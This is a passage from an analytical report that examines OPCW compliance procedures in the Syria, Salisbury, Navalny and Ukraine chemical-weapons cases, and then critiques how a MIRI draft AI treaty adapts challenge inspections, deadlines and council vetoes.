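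Syria had done none of the three things when the 90 days ended. It had still done none of them by May 2026, after five years without its vote and a change of government. The deadline failed to make the Assad government comply. Complying would have meant admitting to attacks the government denied, and the penalty for refusing was mild, since Syria kept its membership and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

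The deadline did supply the "specified time" that Article XII requires, so the Conference could penalize Syria once it expired. Syria was the first member to receive such a penalty, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). A shorter deadline would have worked just as well, since Syria did not use the time. For a violation that can end in weeks, an AI treaty's council could give the accused state a few days to stop and longer to answer questions.

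### Was the attribution team legal?

Russia and Syria opposed the attribution team from the beginning. They argued that the Convention lets the Secretariat establish whether someone has used chemical weapons but does not authorize it to name the attacker. On this view, the 2018 decision amended the treaty by majority vote, avoiding the formal procedure in which Russia alone could have stopped it. They also argued that only the UN Security Council, where Russia also has a veto, may assign responsibility for such attacks.

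Supporters of the team rely on Article VIII, which lets the Conference take decisions on any question within the scope of the Convention. The Conference had already used this power in 2002 to dismiss the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, a step the treaty does not mention. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later set the dismissal aside because Bustani had not had a fair chance to respond, but it accepted that the Conference has "a broad competence" over problems within the Convention's scope. Supporters can also cite Part XI of the annex, which requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons.

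Russia's argument is also hard to reconcile with its conduct in 2011. That year's arrangement for late destruction replaced a fixed treaty date with an open-ended schedule, although no article expressly allowed the Conference to do that. Russia was one of the three states that benefited, and it did not vote against the arrangement.

Russia could answer that the first decision relieved some states of a burden, while the second put a new one on a single state, after the event and over its objection. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but Syria's underlying duties were not new. It had been bound since 2013 to declare its weapons and never to use them. The team can only report its conclusions. The Council and the Conference decide whether a state has broken the treaty, a power the Convention already gave them.

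The claim that only the Security Council can judge compliance is weaker. The Convention lets members refer grave cases to the Security Council, but it also requires the OPCW's Executive Council to deal with doubts about compliance, and nothing in it gives the Security Council sole authority. If it did, the five permanent members could veto any finding against themselves or their allies.

Russia and Syria also attacked the team's methods. The team worked from outside Syria, and its samples and witnesses had often come through opposition networks. This is a real weakness, though Syria was in a poor position to complain about it after refusing to cooperate. The team's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is also lower than the one a criminal court would use.

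Abdulghany reports in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria's new government accepted all of the OPCW's mandates in February 2025, including the attribution team's. The only state under investigation no longer objects, although this does not prove that the 2018 vote was lawful.

Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that the 2018 decision provides for identifying attackers only in Syria, and that members would have to decide separately for any other country. The same argument could therefore delay a case elsewhere by months. An AI treaty could avoid this by stating that inspectors may report who carried out a prohibited training run.

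### Cooperation after Assad

The Assad government fell on 8 December 2024, and the OPCW's inspectors returned in March 2025. In October 2025, the Council credited the new authorities with giving inspectors "unfettered access to sites and personnel" and blamed the old government for more than 11 years of obstruction (OPCW, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, 2025).

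The work has been slow even with a willing host. Syria originally declared 26 locations. The Secretariat believes that more than 100 others may have been involved, and by May 2026 it had visited just over 20 locations. Syria handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents that experts still have to read. In March 2026 the inspectors left the country for several weeks because a regional war made it too dangerous to stay.

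In August 2025, experts from Syria's old weapons programme told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The Secretariat advised the authorities to keep them where they were. It could not arrange a safe visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Someone had removed them on 24 December, and they had reportedly ended up at a local scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that may have come from them. The government opened an investigation.

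Nothing public indicates that anyone meant to deceive the OPCW. The evidence probably disappeared even though the government wanted to help and had been advised to protect it. A request to preserve evidence needs a named person on site who is responsible for it and a way to check remotely, such as seals or cameras. These safeguards would matter even more for computer files.

The attribution team's latest case also shows that much of the delay has nothing to do with obstruction. In January 2026, 3,400 days after the attack, the team reported that the Syrian air force had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The investigation ran from March 2024 to December 2025, and for roughly the second half of it the team had access to Syria, including official documents. It still took more than twice as long as the Ltamenah investigation, which had no access. Better access seems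 to have improved the evidence without making the report quicker, but the cases differ too much for a firm conclusion, since the Kafr Zeita attack was much older and the new documents gave the team more to analyse.

### The undeclared weapons

In May 2026 inspectors visited several undeclared sites in northern coastal and central Syria and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* puts the number of munitions at more than 70 and says the finds included ingredients for sarin. Some of the bombs match those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the rockets were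 of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

This supports some of the earlier findings more than others. The finding that Syria's declaration was incomplete is now beyond serious dispute, because inspectors have seen the undeclared weapons and Syria itself amended the declaration on 15 June 2026.

The finding that the air force dropped sarin on Ltamenah is also stronger. Syria and Russia had denied that the government used chemical weapons, and this was easier to believe when inspectors had watched the only known stockpile leave the country in 2014. Matching bombs in hidden stores make it much more likely that the government had kept the means to carry out the attacks. Abdulghany adds that inspectors found hexamine, a stabiliser that investigators had treated as a chemical signature of the government's sarin. This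 evidence doesn't show which aircraft dropped the sarin or who gave the order. Flight logs might, and the Secretariat has asked Syria for flight records in other cases.

The discoveries add less to the finding about the chlorine attack on the hospital, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical and making gas cylinders doesn't require a secret factory. If the 75 cylinders near Aleppo had still been there, they might have helped investigators understand how the military prepared them as weapons.

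It seems unlikely that anyone planted the evidence, because placing dozens of old chemical bombs at several sites, with matching paperwork, would be a large and dangerous undertaking. There is still good reason to test the munitions and documents carefully, since the new government fought Assad and gains from proving his guilt, and the OPCW had not controlled these sites before its inspectors came.

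So the attribution team and the 29 states that trusted its 2020 report seem to have been right, even though the team had no access to Syria at the time. That is encouraging for an AI treaty, whose inspectors may also have to work from outside the country they are investigating. But confirmation took nine years and required a change of government, which nobody can plan for.

Destroying Syria's remaining chemical weapons quickly is now in some tension with preserving evidence. Old munitions are dangerous to store and tempting to steal, so the Council has allowed Syria to destroy some of them on the spot with the Secretariat's agreement. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026)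 reports that Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November. The Council's rules require both sides to preserve evidence of past attacks, and Abdulghany rightly wants them to take samples and record each site before the munitions are destroyed, since prosecutors may need the samples and records.

### Restoring Syria's rights

The suspension decision required Syria to complete all three measures from July 2020, which the new government could not do soon, although it was cooperating. Of the 26 questions the Secretariat had raised about the original declaration, 19 were still open at the end of June 2026. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, has said he doubts a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, partly because of Israeli air strikes on the sites.

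Members therefore changed the condition. In November 2025 the Conference authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights after "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 states sponsoring the decision. It also approved plans that day for destroying some of the newly declared weapons and for inspecting the places where Syria stores them.

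This was the second time members had replaced a fixed requirement with a judgement about a state's effort, after the stockpile deadline in 2011. Both times the state was destroying its weapons in front of inspectors, and insisting on the original terms would have punished it for cooperating. The change was probably wise in Syria's case, because a government that gains nothing by opening some of its files has less reason to open the rest.

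Because of this flexibility, though, a future violator can expect members to relax their conditions if it waits long enough or changes its leaders. Members would have done better in 2021 to tie each right to a particular step, for example by returning Syria's vote when it amended its declaration and letting it stand for the Council only when the Secretariat had checked the new sites. Syria would then have known which right each step would restore, and members would not have had to rewrite their decision to reward Syria.

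## Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine: quick laboratory reports and ten-day answers

The OPCW took more than three years to report who had attacked Ltamenah, but only 38 days to confirm which poison had put three people in hospital in the English city of Salisbury. The Salisbury work was faster partly because identifying a chemical is easier than identifying an attacker. Britain also controlled the evidence and invited the OPCW's experts to sample it.

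Governments also sent each other formal questions, with a 10-day limit for answers, about the Salisbury case and later about the poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Most of the answers came on time, but none resolved either dispute.

### Ten days to answer, 60 days to escalate

A state can send a clarification request directly to the suspected state or through the Council, and the suspected state must answer within 10 days either way. If the answer is inadequate, a state that went through the Council can ask for a second request, a group of experts and a special session of the Council. After 60 days, it can also ask for a special session of the Conference.

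The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the answer to contain enough information to settle the doubt and to explain how it does so. But nobody has the job of judging whether an answer meets that standard. If the asking state calls it inadequate, the suspected state can disagree.

The group of experts does not solve this, because Article IX gives it no right to enter a site. The Director-General can recruit its members from outside the Secretariat if necessary, and they examine "all available information and data", but if the suspected state hands over nothing, they have little to work with beyond what the accuser already knew.

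The 60 days run from when the Council receives the request. A state that only asks its rival directly does not start the 60-day period, but it can still ask for a session of the Conference by calling the matter urgent. It then needs the support of a third of the members, currently 65 of 193.

### Salisbury: 38 days to a laboratory result

In a technical assistance visit, OPCW experts go to a state that has invited them, usually to collect samples and have them analysed. Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), obliges the Secretariat to give members this kind of help. Because the host has agreed to let the team in, there is no blocking vote and no 108-hour wait for access. There is also no deadline for the report.

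On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey. Britain identified it as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. It accepted the OPCW's offer of help on 14 March, and its formal request went to all members two days later, according to McLeish, in *The Skripal case*. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) and the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) supply most of the later dates:

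| Date in 2018 | Days since the poisoning | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | 9 | Britain briefs the Council, and Russia denies involvement |
| 16 March | 12 | Britain's formal request goes to all members |
| 19 March | 15 | OPCW advance team arrives |
| 21–23 March | 17–19 | Full team works in Britain; the samples reach the OPCW's laboratory on the last day |
| 4 April | 31 | Council votes on a Russian proposal for a joint inquiry |
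| 11 April | 38 | Britain receives the report |
| 12 April | 39 | OPCW publishes a summary |
| 18 April | 45 | Council discusses the report |

The report took 26 days from the formal request and 19 from the arrival of the samples. The team checked the victims' identities against photo documents, took blood samples from them, and collected its own samples from places that might still be contaminated. It also took portions of the samples that British investigators had collected, to check their analysis. Two outside laboratories tested the blood and another two tested the environmental samples. They confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found that it was very pure.

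Britain asked for help again after the same poison harmed two more people in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, one of whom, Dawn Sturgess, died. The OPCW received the request on 13 July, and a team was back in The Hague by 18 July (OPCW, 2018). The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) for Amesbury is dated 4 September, 53 days after the request. That is about twice the 26 days taken at Salisbury, with the same host and the same kind of poison, so 26 days is not a safe estimate of how long an invited team will need.

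The OPCW had answered a narrow question, and Peter Wilson, Britain's ambassador, told the Council on 18 April that neither its report nor the British analysis identified the country or laboratory that had made the poison. Britain based its accusation against Russia on intelligence that Russia had made Novichoks within the past decade, Russia's record of assassinations, and its motive for killing a former spy. A Russian defence ministry expert replied that any modern laboratory with the right equipment and staff could make such chemicals from published formulas. That is a fair objection to treating the chemistry as proof of origin, but it does not address the rest of Britain's case. British prosecutors charged two Russians in September, six months after the attack, after an investigation by about 250 detectives.

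### Russia's objections to the visit

Russia called the Council meeting of 4 April, a week before the report was ready, and proposed a joint British and Russian inquiry. The proposal needed 28 votes, according to Security Council Report (2018), a research organisation that follows the United Nations. It received six, with 15 members against, 17 abstaining, two absent and one not entitled to vote (UK government, 2018).

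Alexander Shulgin, Russia's ambassador, said Russia would accept an investigation's conclusions only if Russians had taken part. The United Kingdom (2018) replied that the Convention does not require a victim to investigate jointly with the likely culprit, and that doing so would be "perverse". Britain's argument was stronger, since a suspect who helps run an inquiry can also slow it down. The Secretariat also needs to work alone for other governments to trust its results.

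Shulgin went further and argued that the Convention did not provide for the kind of assistance Britain was getting. Three weeks earlier, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2018), he had said that Britain could legitimately ask the Secretariat for an independent laboratory analysis. Russia has since cited paragraph 38(e) for two requests of its own, so it evidently sees some use in the paragraph.

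Some of Russia's complaints were about secrecy. In a document that the United Nations (2018) circulated, Russia objected that the public summary did not name the chemical. The full report named it, and Russia received that report along with every other member because Britain had asked the OPCW to share it. Under the OPCW's rules, other members can see the report of a technical assistance visit only if the host agrees.

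Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, also said that a leading laboratory had detected BZ, a different chemical agent. The Director-General explained to the Council that a precursor of BZ was in a control sample that the OPCW had prepared to check the laboratories' work, and that it had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. The OPCW could answer this claim within days because it had controlled the samples throughout.

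### Twenty-four hours or ten days?

On 12 March 2018, Britain summoned the Russian ambassador and gave Russia 24 hours to explain how a Russian-developed nerve agent had come to be in Salisbury. Alexander Shulgin, Russia's representative to the OPCW, called this an ultimatum and told Britain to send a formal request under Article IX, which would give Russia 10 days to reply.

Wilson (2018) argued in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson* that Article IX does not bar a victim of chemical weapons from seeking a quick reply. This is true, but Article IX does not oblige the other state to reply within 24 hours either. Britain would have done better to send a formal request the same day. It would have lost nothing, and Russia could not have shifted the argument to procedure.

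The length of the time limit probably made little difference. According to Wilson, Russia had not formally answered Britain's questions by 18 April, 37 days after Britain asked them. Britain had also asked about Novichoks under Article IX in 2000, and Russia had replied that it had nothing it was required to declare. If Britain is right that Russia was hiding a programme, that reply delayed the programme's discovery by 18 years.

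Russia sent Britain its own questions under Article IX on 13 April and asked for answers by 17 April, although a month earlier it had insisted on 10 days. Britain used all 10 days, and its answers arrived on the evening of 23 April, according to TASS's *Russian mission to OPCW receives UK’s answers to questions on Skripal case* (2018). In May the Russian foreign ministry complained that it had sent about 60 questions on the case in all and that Britain had ignored two-thirds of them, according to Interfax's *London ignored most questions about Skripal case* (2018).

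### Navalny: a visit that never happened

Navalny fell ill on a flight within Russia on 20 August 2020. Doctors in Omsk treated him before he was flown to Germany, which asked the OPCW for help. German, French and Swedish laboratories and two of the OPCW's designated laboratories all found a Novichok, according to *The CWC at 25*. This Novichok was not among those that members had added to the treaty's lists of chemicals the year before, but a poison can be a chemical weapon without being listed, because the lists only guide declarations and inspections.

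Germany could identify the poison because Navalny was being treated there. The aircraft, the first hospital and most of the witnesses were in Russia, and investigators needed access to them to establish how he was poisoned and who was responsible.

Russia made two formal requests of its own that autumn. On 23 September it gave Germany 10 days under Article IX to hand over its test results and Navalny's samples, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. On 1 October it asked the OPCW for technical assistance, but no team ever went. Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Responds to Russian Federation Request Regarding Allegations of Chemical Weapons Use* records that the Director-General replied the next day that a team could leave at short notice, and asked what kind of expertise Russia had in mind.

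The two sides disagree about why. Russia (2022) says it wanted to analyse the samples from Omsk together with OPCW experts and compare the results with the OPCW's, and that the Secretariat let Russia down. According to Arms Control Today's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*, Russia would not agree to the OPCW's terms for the visit.

These accounts are compatible, since the OPCW does not normally work jointly with governments. In the Salisbury case, a British expert watched the OPCW divide the samples and Britain kept a portion of each, but no government took part in the analysis. Russia could presumably have had the same terms and run its own tests for comparison. Its refusal looks more like reluctance to let the OPCW work alone than a dispute about science, although the Secretariat could have tested this by offering a second, joint analysis after the independent one.

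Without waiting for the visit, the European Union imposed sanctions on six senior Russian officials and a chemical research institute on 15 October 2020, 56 days after the poisoning (Roul, 2021).

### The questions of October 2021

On 5 October 2021, more than a year after the poisoning, Britain sent Russia a clarification request on behalf of 45 states. In one of its four parts, Britain asked why Russia had been unable to accept the usual terms for an OPCW visit.

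Russia answered in two days with more than 230 pages, mostly official correspondence between Germany, Russia and the OPCW, along with its own questions for France, Germany, Sweden, Britain and the Secretariat. Shulgin called this a "worthy and legally calibrated response". *The CWC at 25* concludes that the response did not address the four questions.

The Secretariat replied to Russia's questions on 14 October, and the four governments replied on 18 October. The 18th was 11 days after the date of Russia's note, but the tenth day was a Sunday and Russia accepted the replies as on time. However, Russia (2021) called them "bereft of substance". Germany and Britain noted that Russia had still not answered the 45 states, and France told Russia to open a credible investigation of its own, according to Meduza (2021).

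| Request | Days to answer | What the asking side said |
|---|---|---|
| Russia to Britain, April 2018 | 10 | Britain had ignored or evaded most of Russia's questions about the case |
| 45 states to Russia, October 2021 | 2 | Russia had not answered the questions |
| Russia to four states, October 2021 | 11 | On time, but without substance |

The two sides made nearly identical complaints, but their positions differed. Russia could reasonably want to see the laboratory data behind an accusation against it. The Western governments had some reason to withhold details that might show a poisoner how to avoid detection next time. Only Russia could investigate at the scene of the crime, and it had no comparable excuse for saying so little about its inquiries.

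RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026) reports that Russia's current ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, denies that Russia is unwilling to cooperate and says it provides all clarifications on time. He is right about the dates in October 2021, when Russia took only two days to send 230 pages, but those pages left the questions open. A shorter limit, even the five days allowed by one draft AI treaty, would therefore have changed nothing.

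The limit did have a smaller use, which was to get the 45 states a written reply that every other government could read and judge. By the end of the Conference's session that December, 55 states were asking Russia for clarification, still short of the 65 needed for a special session. The October request had not started the 60-day clock because it had gone directly to Russia. The five European states that questioned Russia in March 2026 started the clock by going through the Council.

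### Tear gas in Ukraine

Riot control agents are chemicals, such as tear gas, that briefly irritate the eyes and airways. The Convention allows police to use them but bans them as a method of warfare. Ukraine and Russia each accuse the other of using banned chemicals in their war.

OPCW experts first visited Ukraine on 2 and 3 July 2024, bringing 70 gas detectors and training people to use them, according to Rozei (2024), in *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations*. Ukraine then asked for help with evidence from particular incidents near the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The OPCW issued three reports, and Ukraine asked it to publish each one on the day it was ready:

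| Incidents | Samples | Report | Days from incident to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2024 | 3 | 18 November 2024 | 59 |
| 2, 12 and 14 October 2024 | 9 | 14 February 2025 | 123 to 135 |
| 28 February 2025 | 7 | 20 June 2025 | 112 |

For all three reports, two laboratories separately found CS, a common tear gas, in grenades and in the soil or plants beside them. The later reports took longer partly because the teams made two trips for each, one to collect samples and another to interview witnesses.

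In Ukraine, unlike in Salisbury, national investigators had collected all the samples, so the OPCW's teams spent much of their time checking whether anyone could have tampered with them. They inspected the seals, compared videos from several cameras, filmed the messages on soldiers' phones and interviewed witnesses without Ukrainian officials present. They also recorded what they could not confirm. For the 2 October incident, the OPCW (2025) could not verify the date of a soldier's photograph because the soldier had transferred it to another device.

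The third report has the most detailed evidence about where a grenade came from. A Ukrainian soldier intercepted the video from an approaching drone and recognised power lines across the Dnipro river from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, on the Russian-held side. Another soldier shot the drone down about 30 metres from their position, and two grenades lay in the wreckage. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) repeats this testimony but does not say whose drone it was.

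The reports establish that tear gas grenades were found on the front line and that Ukraine handled the samples properly, but not who used the grenades, how often, or on whose orders. That limit was deliberate. In a note to the Council, the Secretariat said its mandate was "never to look at where the grenades came from", only whether they had been found on the front line, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

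Others have supplied the missing conclusion. *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says the first report implicates Russia. Ukraine told the Conference that it had recorded more than 4,950 Russian attacks with hazardous chemicals between February 2023 and November 2024. The OPCW examined four incidents from that period, fewer than one in a thousand.

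Russia is still the most likely source, since the grenades fell on Ukrainian positions and the witnesses' accounts are detailed and consistent. The alternative is that Ukraine staged the incidents and faked the records well enough to deceive three teams. An investigator would have to test that possibility, but nobody at the OPCW had the authority to do so. Some delegations criticized the first team's methods at the Conference in November 2024, and the Director-General defended its experts in his *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024).

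The inviting state gets a fast answer partly because it chooses the question. Ukraine and Britain both asked what the chemical was, which a laboratory can determine in weeks.

### Russia's invitation

Russia has also invited the OPCW to examine evidence against Ukraine. A Russian official said Russia had sent the OPCW about 40 notes on the subject in three years, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). Russia has asked for a technical assistance visit under paragraph 38(e), which the two sides were still discussing on 25 November 2026, according to Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026).

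Tarabrin blames forces inside the OPCW that do not want experts to find evidence against Ukraine. But he has also said that the two sides must agree on organisational and practical questions, including how to follow the Secretariat's internal procedures, before the visit, which he hopes will take place in 2027 (Popov, 2026, *Тарабрин заявил, что Россия ожидает визит специалистов ОЗХО в 2027 году*).

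This resembles 2020, when the team was ready to go but the terms had not been settled. But these accounts come from Russian officials and state media, and the OPCW may also be reluctant for political reasons. If that reluctance is the cause, an invitation is not enough to get a quick report, because the Secretariat must also be willing to go. Whatever the original reason, the Director-General's pause in operational work from 1 December could now delay the visit.

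If no team left within 24 hours in an investigation of alleged use, the Director-General would have to explain why to the Council. No similar rule applies to technical assistance visits. A short public statement of which terms remain open and which side last replied would let other members judge whether Russia or the Secretariat is holding up the visit.

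## Draft AI agreements that borrow challenge inspections

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of an AI treaty with challenge inspections. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI. The draft has 15 articles and explains the precedents for each, including several from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafters say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and they call their numbers guesses.

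### What the draft limits

The rules for training depend on its size:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP, or over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Under 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |

The drafters' own commentary describes the middle band as needing a report but no approval, which contradicts the article.

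The top limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many operations, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They set it low partly to allow for better training methods. By the estimate they cite, the operations needed for a given ability fall by two-thirds each year. A fixed limit would therefore get weaker, so the head of the treaty's staff may change it immediately in an urgent case. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

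Any cluster with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that its government has declared. Smaller clusters can operate without monitoring. At 40 percent of top speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴, so one small cluster poses little threat. The danger comes from undeclared large clusters or from many small ones working together. To cover the small ones, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, have fast links between them or work on the same task. The draft is less clear about whether several rounds of further training add up, although each round above 10²² FLOP would need the inspectors' approval anyway.

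Governments would have 120 days to register their clusters and move them into declared facilities. Every cluster might have to be close enough to an international airport for inspectors to reach it from there within 12 hours, much like the Convention's rule on points of entry. Inspectors would have continuing access to the declared facilities, so challenge inspections would mostly be for places that a government had left off the register.

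The draft also avoids a difficulty with the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon, which depends on what the owner intends. The draft's Article II treats any unauthorised training over the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for. Inspectors who could establish how many operations the training used would therefore settle most of the legal question.

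### From a question to a ruling

Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council would start with the United States and China, which could add other members. The Coalition Technical Body would be the permanent staff, under a Director-General.

Under Article XI of the draft agreement, a state that doubts another's compliance notifies that state, the Director-General and the council. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within 5 days. Scher and colleagues halved the Convention's 10-day limit because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even 5 days may be too long. If the answer does not settle the matter, the first state can ask the council to judge it and request a challenge inspection.

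Under Article X, the council looks at the evidence and can ask for more, propose an inspection or drop the case. If it calls for an inspection, the suspected state must give access within 24 hours. During that time, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changes the number.

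The deadlines are short because Article XII lets a state act alone, as a last resort, against an attempt to build superintelligence. These "Protective Actions" include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The drafters hope their timetable is "fast enough for parties to wait for rulings before taking Protective Actions". Giving states a reason to wait is a better argument for deadlines than efficiency. In 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria's Barzah research centre instead of requesting an inspection, and an AI treaty would have to offer a process quick enough to persuade governments to use it before resorting to force.

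The rules compare with the Convention's as follows:

| Rule | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 41 elected states | The United States and China, which may add others |
| Answering a question | 10 days | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to answer |
| Who can ask for an inspection | Any member | Any member; the council can also propose one |
| Council's role | Inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it | Inspection goes ahead only if every council member agrees |
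| Time for that decision | 12 hours | No limit |
| Votes of the accuser and the accused | Neither may vote | Both may vote if they are on the council |
| Giving access | 108 hours after the inspectors arrive, plus at least 12 hours' notice | 24 hours after the council's call |
| Choosing inspectors | The accused cannot object once it has notice | The accuser and the accused must both approve them |
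| Searches at the exits | Vehicles, but not people or private passenger cars | People and vehicles |
| Inspections per year | No limit | 20 in any one state |
| Time on site | 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more | No limit |
| Inspectors' report | Preliminary after 72 hours, final after 30 days | No date |
| Finding | 28 of 41 votes, no date | Apparently consensus, no date |
| Notice before leaving the treaty | 90 days | 12 months |

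The MIRI draft halves the time for an answer and cuts the wait for access from at least 120 hours to 24. But the 24 hours start only when the council has agreed to the inspection, and the council has no deadline for that decision, while the Convention's Council has 12 hours. Inspectors could therefore take longer to reach the site under the draft than under the Convention, despite the shorter deadline for access.

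The missing dates for the report and the ruling are a bigger problem, because they defeat the drafters' purpose. A government deciding whether to wait or to bomb a data centre needs to know when the ruling will come, and under this draft it might come in two days or never. This gap would be easier to fix than one in the Convention, where a single state can block an amendment. The MIRI council can amend the treaty by consensus, so at first the United States and China could add a date alone.

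Access within 24 hours is more realistic than it looks, because the MIRI draft would already have put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's declared data centres. Some of them could drive to an undeclared site the same day, whereas OPCW inspectors have to fly in from The Hague, sometimes without visas. However, both states must approve the inspectors, which could undo this advantage. The technical body must keep lists of approved people, but Article X does not bar a state from withdrawing its approval once it knows an inspection is coming.

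The right to search people is also an improvement, but Article X doesn't mention network connections, so a state could still copy the model to another city during the 24 hours.

### Two members, two vetoes

Articles III, X and XI do not bar the inspected state from voting. Since a challenge inspection needs consensus, China and the United States could each block any inspection of their own sites or their allies' sites. Article III also requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, which seems to include a decision that someone broke the treaty. Under the Convention, a powerful state needs 13 other states to join it in blocking a finding, while under this draft it can block one alone.

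The drafters chose this deliberately. They argue that no AI treaty can work without both countries, which is surely right, and that a small council can act and adapt quickly. But the council can do so only when the two countries agree, and they are least likely to agree when there is a suspicion of secret training.

Copying the Convention's ban on voting by the accuser and the accused would not work by itself. If the United States accused China, both council members would be barred from voting, and nobody could approve an inspection. The ban would work if inspections went ahead unless the council voted to block them, because nobody would be left to block one. The United States and China would then each have an automatic right to inspect the other, and the limit of 20 inspections a year would protect both from harassment. In the current draft, that limit does almost nothing for them, because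 neither has to accept any inspections.

Treaties between two countries usually let each side inspect the other directly. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that 58 of 61 verification arrangements in such treaties work this way, based on a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. The MIRI draft is an odd combination because it takes its inspections from a treaty with 193 members and gives control of them to two countries.

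Another version of the draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, under the title *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same 24 hours for access and the same limit of 20 inspections a year, but differs in two ways:

- A majority of the council can approve an inspection, and a majority can change the yearly limit.
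- The inspectors work for an international agency, although the accuser and the accused must still approve them.

This is probably the older text, because the November draft still mentions the agency by name in one of its comments.

A majority rule does not help if the council has only two members, since both would have to agree to an inspection. With three members, two could vote to send inspectors to the third. On a larger council, an accused state would need allies to stop an inspection, as it would under the test-ban treaty. The book version is therefore better at getting inspectors into a powerful country, if that country joins. The United States and China may well refuse to join a treaty under which smaller states could outvote them.

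### What national verification can replace

The November draft partly makes up for the vetoes by requiring the United States and China each to monitor everyone, including each other, with their own satellites, intercepted signals and spies. Members would promise not to interfere with lawful monitoring or hide things from it. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it received, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Informants and their families could get asylum and travel documents.

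A country could still gather evidence if its request for an inspection were vetoed. If the United States suspected that there was a hidden data centre in China, it could use satellites to look for new power lines and cooling equipment, compare China's register with known chip sales, and question an engineer who had left the project. If China then vetoed an inspection, the veto would be grounds for more suspicion but not proof, since China might be protecting an unrelated military site.

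Other governments would have less reason to be convinced, because they would hear an accusation from one superpower and a denial from the other, with no report from independent inspectors. During the talks on the Convention, the United States wanted each state to judge compliance for itself. The MIRI draft would in practice leave that judgment to two states. A third country that suspected either of them could only appeal to a council on which the suspect had a veto.

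If a veto prevented a ruling, the accuser would also face a dangerous choice about whether to take a Protective Action, the strongest measure the treaty still offered, on its own judgement of the evidence. The council is supposed to review each such action afterwards, but a council member that had bombed a data centre could apparently veto any criticism of the attack. Independent intelligence can provide much of the evidence that a blocked inspection would have produced, but the two sides would still lack a ruling they both accept.

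### Inspections that no state has to request

Both MIRI versions let the council propose an inspection without a request from a member, using analysis from the treaty's staff. Council members must still agree to treat somebody as a suspect. A June 2026 proposal from Uppsala University would remove that step.

It came out of a two-day event in April 2026, at which about 60 arms control specialists and students worked with the university's treaty data. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a new organisation with three kinds of checks:

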